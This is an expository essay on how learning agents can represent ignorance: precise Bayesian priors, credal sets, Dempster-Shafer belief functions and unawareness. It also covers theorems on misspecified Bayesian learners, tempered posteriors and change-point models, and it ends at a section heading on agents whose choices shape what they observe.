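# How agents should represent ignorance, and what the choice does to learning

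## Uncertainty, ignorance and unawareness: the basic ideas

An agent that learns from experience, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, has to act before it knows everything relevant to its choice. Theories of rational belief differ over how the agent should represent what it does not know. In the orthodox theory, Bayesianism, the agent assigns a probability to every possibility and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed alternatives in which probabilities do not represent all of the agent's ignorance. The agent may hold several probability distributions at once without ranking them, or it may allow for possibilities it has not thought of. Critics of Bayesianism think the choice of theory matters for learning, because an agent that turns all its ignorance into probabilities makes up its mind too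 soon and then finds it hard to change.

An agent that knows nothing about a coin has no reason to favour either side, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2. It gives the same answer for a second coin, which it has seen land heads 500 times in a thousand tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the weight of evidence, meaning how much of it there is, from the balance of evidence, meaning which way it points. The evidence about the two coins has the same balance but very different weight, and the number 1/2 reflects only the balance. A single number therefore cannot distinguish the two states, and the dispute is over what the agent should add to it.

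In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction between "risk", where the odds are known, as in roulette, and "uncertainty", where nobody has a basis for working them out. His terms have caused some confusion, because most people who use probability call both "uncertainty". It is safer to use "uncertainty" only when an agent does not know which of several stated possibilities is true but gives each a probability, and to use "unmodelled ignorance" for whatever the agent does not describe by a probability. The unknown coin can then be a case of either, depending on whether the agent describes it by a probability.

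### How a precise agent learns

A precise agent is one whose beliefs form a single probability distribution. It begins with a hypothesis space, the set of descriptions of the world among which it divides its belief. For the coin, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use a space with one hypothesis for every bias between 0 and 1, where the hypothesis with bias 0.7, say, gives heads a probability of 0.7 on each toss. The agent's distribution over these hypotheses before it sees any data is its prior. When data D arrive, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis h:

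P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / P(D)

The update thus multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how probable that hypothesis made the data, and dividing by P(D) keeps the total at 1. To predict the next toss, the agent averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. This averaging hides the difference between the two coins. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an agent that spreads its belief evenly over all biases and an agent that is certain the coin is fair both predict heads with probability 1/2.

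Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among the hypotheses in the agent's hypothesis space. If the truth is in that space, the learning problem is realizable; if not, the agent's model is misspecified, and no amount of data will move belief onto the truth. For the agent just described, the problem is realizable if the coin's bias is constant, but not if somebody swaps the coin halfway through. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that learning methods normally assume the model is valid, and they doubt that much else is practical, since the agent would otherwise have to weigh whole hypothesis spaces against one another. Very flexible families of hypotheses, such as large neural networks, nearly remove the risk of misspecification, but they need more data. Even then the agent relies on other assumptions, such as that tomorrow's data will come from the same source as today's.

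### The precise agent's reply

Defenders of the single distribution can point out that the question about the coins was badly put, because it covered only the probability of heads. A precise agent also has a distribution over the coin's bias.

The usual choice for such a distribution is the Beta family. A Beta(a, b) distribution acts as a count of a heads and b tails: it gives heads a probability of a/(a + b), and each new head or tail adds 1 to a or b. Beta(1,1) is the uniform distribution, the natural candidate for the unknown coin. Beta(500,500) is about what an agent would have after a thousand tosses split evenly between heads and tails. Both give heads a probability of 1/2. If each coin then lands heads once, the probability rises to 2/3 for the unknown coin but only to 501/1001, or about 0.5005, for the familiar one. The difference between ignorance and knowledge therefore lies in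 how the agent is disposed to respond to evidence, even before any arrives.

A distribution over the bias is a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over probabilities. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, distinguish agents that have one from agents that do not. Their "probabilistic agent" chooses a single hypothesis and predicts from it as if it had no doubt about it, as many machine-learning systems do. Their "Bayesian agent" keeps the full distribution. The complaint that one number hides ignorance is fair for the probabilistic agent but mostly doesn't apply to the Bayesian agent.

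A common way to measure the difference, which Hofman and colleagues set out before criticising it, starts with the entropy of the prediction. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The method then subtracts the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The remainder is the uncertainty due to ignorance of the hypothesis. For both coins, the total entropy is one bit. About 0.28 bits of that come from not knowing the bias under the uniform prior, compared with less than a thousandth of a bit under Beta(500,500).

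The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts all this but objects that it leaves something out. Many people would rather bet on the familiar coin than on the unknown one, but an agent that maximises expected value has no reason to, because either bet wins with probability 1/2. Whether that preference is rational is a question for decision theory, where Daniel Ellsberg's urns are the standard case. The objection has much less force for learning. If the agent can watch one toss before betting on the next, watching the unknown coin raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3, while watching the familiar coin barely changes it. A precise agent therefore has a reason to investigate exactly where it is ignorant, provided that it looks ahead and has a reasonable prior.

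### Where the prior comes from

The second proviso is harder to meet. The traditional way to choose an ignorant prior is the principle of indifference, which Laplace used. It says to give possibilities equal probabilities if nothing favours one over another. But those probabilities depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. An agent about to draw a ball from an urn gives red a probability of 1/2 if it divides the outcomes into red and not red, but 1/3 if it divides them into red, blue and green, even though it knows the same things about the urn's contents in both cases.

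The same difficulty is sharper for quantities on a continuous scale. Suppose a cube's side is between 1 and 3 centimetres. If the agent spreads its belief evenly over the length, the chance that the side is below 2 centimetres is 1/2. If it spreads its belief evenly over the volume, which runs from 1 to 27 cubic centimetres, the chance of the same event is 7/26, or about 0.27. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less artificial example from climate science, where researchers can describe the same feature of a cloud by how long ice stays in it or by how fast the ice falls. One is the inverse of the other, so a uniform distribution over the first is not uniform over the second.

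Several repairs are available. The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised priors that give consistent answers however one rescales the parameter. For the coin, his rule yields Beta(1/2, 1/2). After a single head, this prior gives a probability of 3/4 for heads on the next toss, while the uniform prior gives 2/3. His rule doesn't solve the urn problem, because red still gets 1/2 with two outcomes and 1/3 with three. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that an agent's choice of language encodes some of its evidence, so an agent with a word for each colour knows something that an agent with fewer colour words does not. This seems right in some cases and strained in others. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, requires that rational belief not depend on irrelevant differences of presentation, and argues that sets of probabilities meet this requirement better than single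 probabilities do.

An agent's arbitrary choice of prior often makes little difference once it has learned from data. Suppose that an agent draws 100 balls, putting each one back, and 60 are red. If it began with a uniform prior over the proportion of red, it now assigns probability 0.598 to the next ball being red. If it began with a uniform prior over the proportions of three colours, it assigns 0.592. The choice of prior still matters if the data are few, if the agent's own choices stop it from getting more data, or if the prior gave the truth no probability. An argument that learning is fragile has to show that agents are often in one of those situations.

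### Norton's argument

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks the problem goes deeper than an awkward choice of partition. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin 2014) presents his argument that probability cannot distinguish evidence that is neutral about a claim from evidence against it. Someone who has no idea how long *The Tempest* is, and finds some 20,000 lengths equally plausible, must give a probability of 1/20,000 to the claim that it has exactly 16,633 words. The claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet* also gets a tiny probability, but because there is overwhelming evidence against it.

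This confusion can spoil later learning. If a theory implies that the play has 16,633 words and a count confirms it, Bayes' rule multiplies the theory's probability by 20,000, but only because the agent represented its ignorance by giving each possible count a probability of 1 in 20,000. Norton is mainly objecting to reasoning of this form in cosmology, where physicists put a uniform prior on a constant of nature that their theories don't constrain, then treat the observed value as a surprise that needs explaining.

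A precise agent has an answer to the example. If it had no reason beforehand to favour the theory, it had to divide the probability it gave to theories of that kind equally among 20,000 of them, each made to fit a different number. The large factor just offsets that division. But this answer works only if the agent spreads its prior properly, which again depends on how it divides the possibilities.

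Norton concludes that ignorance needs a representation that does not obey the laws of probability. Belief in "A or B" should not exceed belief in A when the agent is equally ignorant of both. Redescribing the possibilities should make no difference, and ignorance about a claim should be the same as ignorance about its negation. No single probability distribution meets these conditions. Even a uniform distribution over a range commits the agent to definite opinions. Benétreau-Dupin (2018) remarks in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* that such an agent must hold that the quantity is three times as likely to lie in a given third of the range as in a given ninth.

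### Keeping some ignorance apart

Benétreau-Dupin proposes keeping probabilities but dropping the requirement that an agent have only one distribution. An imprecise agent holds a credal set, which is a set of distributions with no weights attached, and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. Theorists usually take the set to be closed and convex, so that it includes its limits and every mixture of its members. The lower probability of an event is its smallest probability under any distribution in the set, and the upper probability is its largest.

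If the coin is known to be fair, the set contains only distributions that give heads probability 1/2. For the unknown coin, the set can contain every probability from 0 to 1, which makes the agent's belief vacuous. Heads and tails then each have lower probability 0 and upper probability 1. This treats heads and tails symmetrically without implying that the agent knows the odds. The set also meets Norton's other demands, but it is useless for learning, because the belief remains vacuous after every member of the set is updated. Statisticians who use credal sets prefer wide intervals that stop short of 0 and 1.

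Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain why sets are suited to representing ignorance. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so an agent can make one possibility more probable only by making others less so, whereas it can add a candidate to a set without taking anything from those already there. However, a set has no gradations. A far-fetched distribution has the same standing as a sensible one if both are members, and where to draw the boundary may be as arbitrary as the choice of a prior. The width of the interval is also an unreliable guide to the amount of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom reports that a coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is biased towards tails. The agent now has more evidence, but its interval should still be wide. Some philosophers reject the whole approach. Elga (2010), in *Subjective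 Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues from a case about successive bets that perfectly rational agents always have sharp probabilities.

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another way of leaving belief unassigned. In their theory, the agent distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of outcomes, rather than over single outcomes as in ordinary probability. Its belief in an event is the sum of the masses on sets inside the event, and the event's plausibility is the sum of the masses on sets that overlap it. For a fair coin, the agent puts 1/2 on {heads} and 1/2 on {tails}, so belief and plausibility are both 1/2 for each side. For the unknown coin, it puts all its mass on the set {heads, tails}, so heads and tails each have belief 0 and plausibility 1. An agent with a partly reliable tip that the next toss will be heads might put 0.6 on {heads} and leave 0.4 on {heads, tails}. Its belief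 in heads is then 0.6, but its belief in tails is still 0, because the possibility that the tip is worthless is not evidence for tails.

Belief and plausibility behave here like lower and upper probabilities, and each such belief function corresponds to a credal set. The theory differs mainly in its rule for combining evidence from separate sources. Either representation lets us measure ignorance about a claim as 1 minus the lower probability of the claim minus the lower probability of its negation, a measure the philosopher Franz Huber has discussed. It is 1 for the unknown coin, 0.4 for the tip and 0 for the fair coin. A precise agent scores 0 on every claim, however poor the evidence.

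### Choosing with a set of probabilities

A precise agent picks the option with the highest expected value. An imprecise agent has a range of expected values for each option and needs a further rule. Suppose it can choose between 40 euros for certain and a ticket that pays 100 euros if a coin lands heads, and its probabilities for heads run from 0.3 to 0.7. The ticket's expected value is then between 30 and 70 euros, depending on which probability it uses.

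Under maximin, which statisticians also call Γ-minimax, the agent chooses the option whose worst expected value over the credal set is highest. The ticket's worst expected value is 30 euros, so the agent takes the 40 euros. Maximality is more permissive and rules out an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every member of the set. The ticket has the higher expected value if the probability of heads is above 0.4, and the cash does if it is below 0.4. The set includes probabilities on both sides, so maximality allows both options and something else has to decide between them. If the sure payment falls to 25 euros, the ticket has the higher expected value under every member, so both rules choose it. A precise agent that gives heads a probability of 1/2 would take the ticket in both cases.

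The decision rule affects learning because an agent's choices can determine what it sees. Suppose the coin is tossed only if the agent takes the ticket. A maximin agent that considers only the present choice will take the 40 euros every time they are offered. It therefore never sees a toss, and its interval stays at 0.3 to 0.7. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the agent forgoes an average of 30 euros a round. An agent with imprecise probabilities can thus still settle on a choice too early, and its performance depends on its decision rule as well as its beliefs.

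### Possibilities that are not on the list

A credal set, however wide, covers only possibilities that the agent has named. Every distribution in the vacuous set for the coin still gives "heads or tails" a probability of 1. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what happens if a new rule allows a toss to count as "invalid", or if someone exchanges the coin for another between tosses. Neither the precise agent nor the imprecise one included these possibilities in its description of the world, and replacing the single distribution with a credal set would not have added them.

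Unawareness is the kind of unmodelled ignorance in which a possibility is missing from the description, rather than listed without a weight. Some unawareness is unavoidable, because every model takes something for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* gives the case of someone who draws marbles from an urn to estimate its contents, and who assumes without question that she sees the colours correctly and that the draws are independent. Elsewhere the Encyclopedia quotes an example of Elga's, in which a man pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Predicting the next item is hard mostly because nobody could list the possible outcomes.

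The standard way to allow for an incomplete list of hypotheses is to add a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. A precise agent can do this, and might give the catch-all a probability of 0.05. But to apply Bayes' rule, the agent also needs the probability of the data given the catch-all, and "something else is going on" does not imply a definite probability for a run of thirteen heads. If the agent assigns heads a probability of 1/2 on each toss, the catch-all makes the same predictions as the fair-coin hypothesis, so no sequence of tosses can favor it over that hypothesis. If the agent assigns heads a higher probability, it has begun to describe a particular alternative. The agent also needs some way of specifying new hypotheses within the catch-all when the old ones fail.

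### What the critics claim, and how to test it

The case against turning all ignorance into probability has three parts, and each could be true without the others.

One part concerns premature commitment, in which an agent stops gathering or heeding evidence while it still has an error that more evidence could correct. Confidence alone is not a sign of this, since good evidence should make an agent confident. The critics need cases in which a precise agent stops exploring, or keeps observing without correcting its error, while an agent that represents some of its ignorance separately discovers its mistake. It would support the defenders if the precise agent also discovered the mistake once it was made to explore a little more.

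Any agent does worse with a worse prior, but learning is fragile only if a small fault in the prior or the model can cause a large loss that persists as data accumulate. The natural measure of this loss is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Evidence that slight faults cause such losses for precise agents, but little or no loss for imprecise ones, would support the critics.

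The remaining part is about recovery from error. We can measure it by how many observations an agent needs, or how much regret it accumulates, to get from favouring a wrong hypothesis back to near-best prediction or choice. Suppose someone secretly replaces each of the two coins with a two-headed coin. The agent with the Beta(1,1) prior predicts heads with probability 0.9 after 8 tosses, while the agent with Beta(500,500) needs 4,000. The second agent learned correctly from its thousand tosses, but it is now slow because its hypothesis space doesn't include the possibility of a swap. Critics will see this as the poor recovery they complain about.

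Yet a small change to the second agent's prior would fix this. If it had allowed one chance in a thousand that the coin it now holds is two-headed, 13 heads in a row would have raised its prediction above 0.9. So a precise agent's slow learning is, by itself, weak evidence for the critics' claim. A test of that claim has to give both kinds of agent the same data, hypotheses and amount of exploration, and include a precise agent with a better prior. If that agent does as well as the imprecise one, the poor prior caused the slow learning. If it still does worse, or if nobody could have written down the better prior without already knowing the answer, the result supports the critics.

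## Theorems on learners whose hypotheses leave out the truth

Learners that only observe and predict are the easiest to reason about. Someone who records coin tosses doesn't influence them, so evidence that could correct a mistake keeps arriving whatever that person believes. Agents whose choices determine what they observe lack this advantage. Learners that only observe and predict have strong guarantees when their hypothesis space contains the truth, and those guarantees favour the defenders of using a single distribution to represent ignorance. The critics' better examples involve learners whose hypotheses leave out the truth.

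### When the truth is among the hypotheses

Log loss is a standard measure of predictive success. After each observation, the learner's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The probabilities of successive outcomes multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total loss over a sequence is −ln of the probability the learner gave to the whole sequence.

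Take a precise agent that gives prior weight w to a hypothesis h and predicts by averaging over all its hypotheses. Its probability for the data D is a sum with one term for each hypothesis. One of those terms is w × P(D | h), and none of the others is negative, so:

P(D) ≥ w × P(D | h)

−ln P(D) ≤ −ln P(D | h) + ln(1/w)

If an agent gives weight w to a hypothesis h and h is true, the agent's total loss exceeds that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most ln(1/w), however long the agent goes on predicting. This bound is 6.9 for a weight of 1/1000, and only twice that for a weight of one in a million.

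Favouring a worse hypothesis at the start therefore does little lasting harm. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and the agent initially favours a 0.4 chance of heads over a 0.6 chance by 1,000 to one. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A hundred tosses produce 20 more heads than tails on average, so the agent reaches even odds after about 85 tosses.

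When the hypotheses form a continuum, no single one has positive weight, so the bound depends on how much weight the prior puts near the truth. The total excess loss then keeps growing, but slowly. Suppose a fair coin lands heads in exactly half of its tosses. After 1,000 tosses, the total loss of an agent with a uniform prior over the coin's bias is about 3.2 higher than that of someone who knows the coin is fair. After a million tosses, it is about 6.7 higher.

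When the hypothesis space is very rich, a Bayesian can fail to converge on the truth even though the space contains it, as Diaconis and Freedman (1986) showed in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*. According to Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, those failures come from priors that put exponentially little weight in the neighbourhood of the truth. So besides realizability, the learner needs a prior that puts enough weight near the truth, which is easy to arrange for a coin but hard to check when a hypothesis has infinitely many parameters.

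### When the truth is missing

The derivation of the log-loss bound does not assume that h is true, so a misspecified learner still predicts nearly as well, in total log loss, as the best of its hypotheses. But even the best hypothesis may predict poorly, and the learner may be badly wrong about how good that hypothesis is.

To say where its belief goes, we need a measure of how far a hypothesis is from the truth. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the true distribution of an observation and Q is the hypothesis, it is

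D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It equals the average extra log loss per observation for someone who predicts with Q rather than P, and it is zero only if the two agree. For a fair coin, the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6 both have a divergence of 0.020, and the hypothesis 0.7 has one of 0.087. A learner that considers all three will soon give up 0.7, which on average falls behind the others by a factor of about 800 every hundred tosses.

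In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved the general result that, under certain conditions, belief ends up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The learner settles on the closest hypothesis if there is only one, but Berk gave an example with several in which belief never settles into a stable division among them. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), he gave conditions for convergence to a single point and found that belief converges this way in the exponential family, which includes the coin-tossing and normal models. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the convergence result to infinite-dimensional hypothesis spaces, under extra conditions on the prior and on the size of the space.

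Settling on the closest hypothesis can be satisfactory. Wu and Martin (2020) note in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* that the closest hypothesis in an exponential family has the correct mean, even if it is wrong about everything else.

A learner whose model is wrong can converge on the right value and still overstate its confidence. Suppose it estimates a mean from a set of measurements and assumes that their variance is 1 when it is 9. Its estimate converges on the true mean, but its 95 per cent interval is a third as wide as it should be and contains the true mean only about 49 per cent of the time. More data does not help, because the interval and the typical error shrink at the same rate.

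### Two wrong coins

Ties between wrong hypotheses do more damage. Suppose that a coin is fair, but the learner considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads and gives each a prior probability of 1/2. Each toss moves the log odds between the two hypotheses up or down by 0.405 with equal probability, so the log odds follow a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 1,000 tosses, one standard deviation is a surplus of about 32 heads or tails, which gives odds of 1.5 to the power 32, or about 430,000 to one. The learner will hold odds at least that extreme in roughly a third of runs, and odds above 7,000 to one in half of them, even though the two hypotheses are equally wrong and the data give no real reason to prefer either.

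Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated that unfounded certainty becomes more common in this example as evidence accumulates. After 1,000 tosses, the probability of each hypothesis lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27 per cent of runs, those with between 495 and 505 heads. That share falls to 9 per cent after 10,000 tosses and to below 1 per cent after a million.

The learner also gets worse at predicting. Before the first toss, it averaged its two hypotheses and gave heads a probability of 1/2, which was correct. By the thousandth toss, its probability for heads is probably close to 0.4 or 0.6. If that probability is 0.6, the learner will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that returns one euro on heads, and at that price it loses an average of 10 cents a toss. Its odds between the two hypotheses will eventually return to even, but the expected wait is infinite.

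An exact tie is artificial, so Yang and Zhu also compared 0.42 with 0.6. The learner eventually settles on 0.42, which is slightly less wrong. But after 1,000 tosses it gives the worse hypothesis more than 99 per cent probability in 14.8 per cent of runs, and the risk of that stays above 1 per cent until about 11,600 tosses. In their words, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". This happens only when the hypotheses err in opposite directions. If the choice is between 0.4 and 0.42, the learner settles on 0.42 without first becoming confident in 0.4.

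Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why researchers who infer evolutionary trees from DNA often get probabilities near 100 per cent, sometimes for different trees from the same data. Every such analysis assumes a simplified model of how DNA changes. In one simulation, Yang and Zhu generated DNA for four species from a known tree, letting some sites evolve faster than others, and analysed it as if all sites evolved at the same rate. With 1,000 sites, the analysis gave a wrong tree a probability above 99 per cent in 3.8 per cent of the datasets. With 10,000 sites, it did so in 16.6 per cent. Here too, the analysis would settle on the true tree in the limit of unlimited data, but a biologist with a genome of ordinary size may be working in the range where more data makes confident errors more common.

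Some of this can happen without misspecification. Yang and Zhu also consider a perfectly balanced scale and two hypotheses, one that it reads low by some unknown amount and another that it reads high. Both can come arbitrarily close to the truth, yet as the data grow, the probability of the first behaves like a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. This is fairly harmless, since anyone who looks at the estimated errors will see that both are nearly zero. The case of the two coins is more serious, because 0.4 and 0.6 make different predictions.

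### Adding the missing hypothesis

A defender of Bayesian updating can call all this user error, as Yang and Zhu acknowledge, because the learner left out the fair coin. Putting it back is easy. Suppose the learner gives the fair coin a probability of only 1/1000 and splits the rest between 0.4 and 0.6. If 516 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads, it will favour the fair coin over 0.6 by about 2,000 to one. Without the fair coin among its hypotheses, the learner would have favoured 0.6 over 0.4 by about 430,000 to one on the same data.

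The learner might have noticed the omission if it had compared its favourite hypothesis with the data directly. The hypothesis 0.6 predicts about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, and the observed 516 is more than five standard deviations below that. Bayes' rule only compares the stated hypotheses with one another, so a learner needs a separate check, of the kind statisticians run, to find out that all of them are bad.

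I think the reply succeeds for the coin and only partly for the trees.

In biology, the counterpart of the fair coin is a tree in which several species split off at once, and biologists doubt that this happens. Yang and Zhu add that the results remain extremely sensitive to how much weight the prior gives such trees. They also object on principle that a good method of inference should not depend so heavily on having exactly the right model.

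Another approach is to estimate how easily the data could have come out differently. The bootstrap does this by drawing new datasets at random from the observed one and repeating the analysis on each. With 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, about 84 per cent of the redrawn datasets favour 0.6, a far more sensible figure than 430,000 to one. Yang and Zhu note that as the data grow, bootstrap support for the two wrong coins spreads evenly between 0 and 1 instead of piling up at those two values.

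The question was still open in 2024, when the blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* pointed out that statisticians are usually content with Bayesian updating for continuous parameters but uneasy about using it to choose between separate models, although either kind of problem can be rewritten as the other. A commenter on the post recommends Huggins and Miller's "bagged" posteriors, which average the Bayesian posterior over bootstrap datasets.

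### A failure in ordinary regression

In the coin example, no available hypothesis was any good. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments are more troubling because the learner had a hypothesis available that was right about everything it needed to predict.

The learner had to predict a number from up to 50 input variables. The true rule was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise. The learner considered linear rules that used the first p inputs, for every p from 0 to 50, and assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. This assumption was correct in one set of runs. In the other set, each data point had a 50% chance of being "easy", with every input and the output exactly zero. The remaining points followed the true rule with twice the usual noise variance, which kept the average variance the same. The correct rule was still in the hypothesis space and the easy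 points lay exactly on it, so only the assumption of constant noise was false.

Standard Bayesian updating performed very well when the assumption held. When it failed, the learner shifted its belief to rules with far too many inputs, predicted badly and underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but later with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with an unlimited number, though they have not proved this for regression. In a related experiment with polynomial curves, the learner did well when it saw only the difficult points, but worse when the data also included points that lay exactly on the right curve.

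Learning here is fragile in the sense the critics' argument requires. Changing the prior over the number of inputs made no visible difference. However, Grünwald and van Ommen describe their set-up as "evilly chosen", and the effect was smaller when they moved the easy points and gave them a little noise. The problem is also not limited to Bayesian methods. In the longer, earlier version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found that cross-validation and two common non-Bayesian criteria for choosing a model also had serious problems with these data.

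The log-loss bound held throughout but did not prevent large squared error, because an average of several hypotheses need not resemble any of them. For example, the half-and-half average of 0.4 and 0.6 predicts heads with probability 0.5, which neither hypothesis does. In the regression, rules with many inputs make nearly the same predictions at the easy points, where all the inputs are zero, and different predictions elsewhere. Their averaged prediction is therefore narrow at the easy points and spread out at the others, which approximates the uneven noise that no single hypothesis can represent. This gives the average a very good log loss even though the individual rules are bad. But the learner's best guess at the output depends on the coefficients in those rules, so its squared error is large.

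Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because log loss also measures how much a code based on the predictions can compress the data, and the average compresses the data better than the best single hypothesis. This can happen only if some average of hypotheses is closer to the truth than every hypothesis by itself. It can also be detected, because if the learner's prior and model were right, the average would have at most an e^−K chance of beating a hypothesis drawn from the prior by K or more in total log loss. In one run, after about 90 observations, the learner had seen an event to which its own assumptions gave a probability below e^−30, or about one in ten trillion.

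### Slowing the update

Their repair is to make the learner respond less strongly to data. They raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, called the learning rate:

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h)^η

With η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with η = 0 the learner learns nothing. With η = 1/2, an agent that starts from Beta(1,1) counts each head as half a head. Statisticians call the result a tempered or generalized posterior.

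Grünwald and van Ommen show that, in their setting, a small enough η makes the tempered update identical to ordinary Bayesian updating in a different model that does contain the truth. The usual convergence theorems then apply. Nobody could write that model down in advance, because its definition refers to the true distribution, but its existence explains why tempering works. Convergence takes roughly 1/η times as long with tempering.

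The learner still has to find a suitable η. An obvious Bayesian idea is to put a prior on η and infer it from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen tried this in a version of the experiment with a fixed number of inputs, and it did not restrain the learner nearly enough. This method scores each η by the log loss of the averaged prediction, which hypercompression makes misleadingly low.

Their own method, SafeBayes, scores learning rates differently. It goes through the data in order once for each learning rate η in a range from 1 down to 1/256. Before each observation, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier data, then records the average log loss of a hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. It picks the η with the smallest total loss. A randomly drawn hypothesis cannot benefit from averaging, so an η scores well only if the posterior is concentrated on hypotheses that predict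 well individually. In the regression experiments, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary updating when the model was right and far better when it was wrong. It needed about twice as many observations in the wrong-model runs as in the correct-model runs, as one would expect when half of them carry almost no information.

With this repair, the learner still has one distribution over its hypotheses, so it doesn't represent any of its ignorance separately. But it no longer follows Bayes' rule as written, and it chooses η by a procedure that a prior over η failed to reproduce. Defenders of the single distribution can cite this result in their favor, but defenders of strict Bayesian updating would at least have to explain where η comes from.

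Later researchers proposed other ways to choose the learning rate η. Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three of them, mainly checking whether a 95 per cent interval contains the right value 95 per cent of the time. One method sets η so that the learner expects to gain as much information from the data as it would if the model were right. Another matches the posterior's spread to that of a form of bootstrap. The third, by Syring and Martin, adjusts η until the intervals have the right coverage in resampled data. In the earlier example with a true variance of 9 and an assumed variance of 1, a learning rate of 1/9 would make the interval exactly wide enough, given a flat prior.

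Wu and Martin found that Syring and Martin's method tended to give the best coverage. This is not very surprising, since the method is designed for coverage and Martin co-wrote both papers. In some of the examples, they found the misspecification too severe for any of the methods. They also report that when the model is right, tempering with any η below 1 secures convergence if the prior puts enough weight near the truth, whereas ordinary updating needs further conditions.

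Tempering helps a learner find the best hypothesis it has, but it can't make up for the lack of a good one. For the learner with two wrong coins, a fixed learning rate only delays extreme odds. With η = 0.1, a surplus of 32 heads gives odds of less than 4 to one. But the random walk continues with smaller steps, and after a million tosses a surplus of one standard deviation gives odds of about 10^17 to one.

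### After a change

The regression learner made a false assumption about noise. A learner can also falsely assume that the world stays the same, and in that case a fix that stays within probability theory works very well.

Suppose that a coin lands heads either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, and that the learner begins with even odds between the two. For the first 200 tosses, the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80 per cent by four, and each tail divides them by four. On average there are 120 more heads than tails, which gives odds of about 10^72 to one. Then somebody swaps in a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. If the learner assumes that the coin never changes, it needs another 200 tosses on average for tails to cancel the surplus of heads. During those tosses it confidently predicts the wrong side, and its excess log loss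 totals about 166.

Suppose the learner now allows a 1 per cent chance of a swap before each toss, so after every update it moves 1 per cent of each hypothesis's probability to the other. Its odds before a toss can never exceed 99 to one, however long the run of heads. After the swap, six tosses of average evidence are enough to return it to even odds.

This learner is an ordinary precise agent with a larger hypothesis space. Each hypothesis is an entire history that specifies when the coin changed, and the log-loss bound applies to these histories. In a sequence of 400 tosses, the history with a single swap after toss 200 has prior weight 1/2 × 0.01 × 0.99^398, so the agent's excess loss is at most 9.3, compared with 166 for the learner that ruled out change.

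The agent doesn't need a good estimate of how often coins change. If it gave a change only a one-in-a-million chance per toss, it would still recover after about 17 tosses of average evidence. The prior can be wrong by a factor of 10,000 here with little harm, as long as it isn't zero. The agent also doesn't need to know the new bias in advance. For example, one of the models in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* applies a fresh Beta distribution after each change point.

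Both successful repairs, the fair coin and the swap, add very little to the learner's loss, because ln(1/w) is small even for hypotheses that it considers far-fetched. This is a strong argument for generous priors, and it weakens the claim that probability itself makes learners slow to recover. But the repairs required someone to think of those hypotheses first. Suppose that after toss 200 the coin starts to alternate strictly between heads and tails. The learner that allows for swaps treats each head as evidence for the 80 per cent coin and each tail as evidence for the other. It ends up giving each outcome that occurs a probability of about 0.4, so it predicts worse than someone who says 1/2 every time. This continues indefinitely, because none of its hypotheses allows one toss to depend on the last.

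## Theorems on agents whose choices decide what they observe

An agent that chooses what to try gets no more evidence about an option once it gives that option up, so its opinion of the option stops changing. A mistake that would cause a spectator only a limited total loss can then cause the agent a loss in every later round.

### Giving up on a good option

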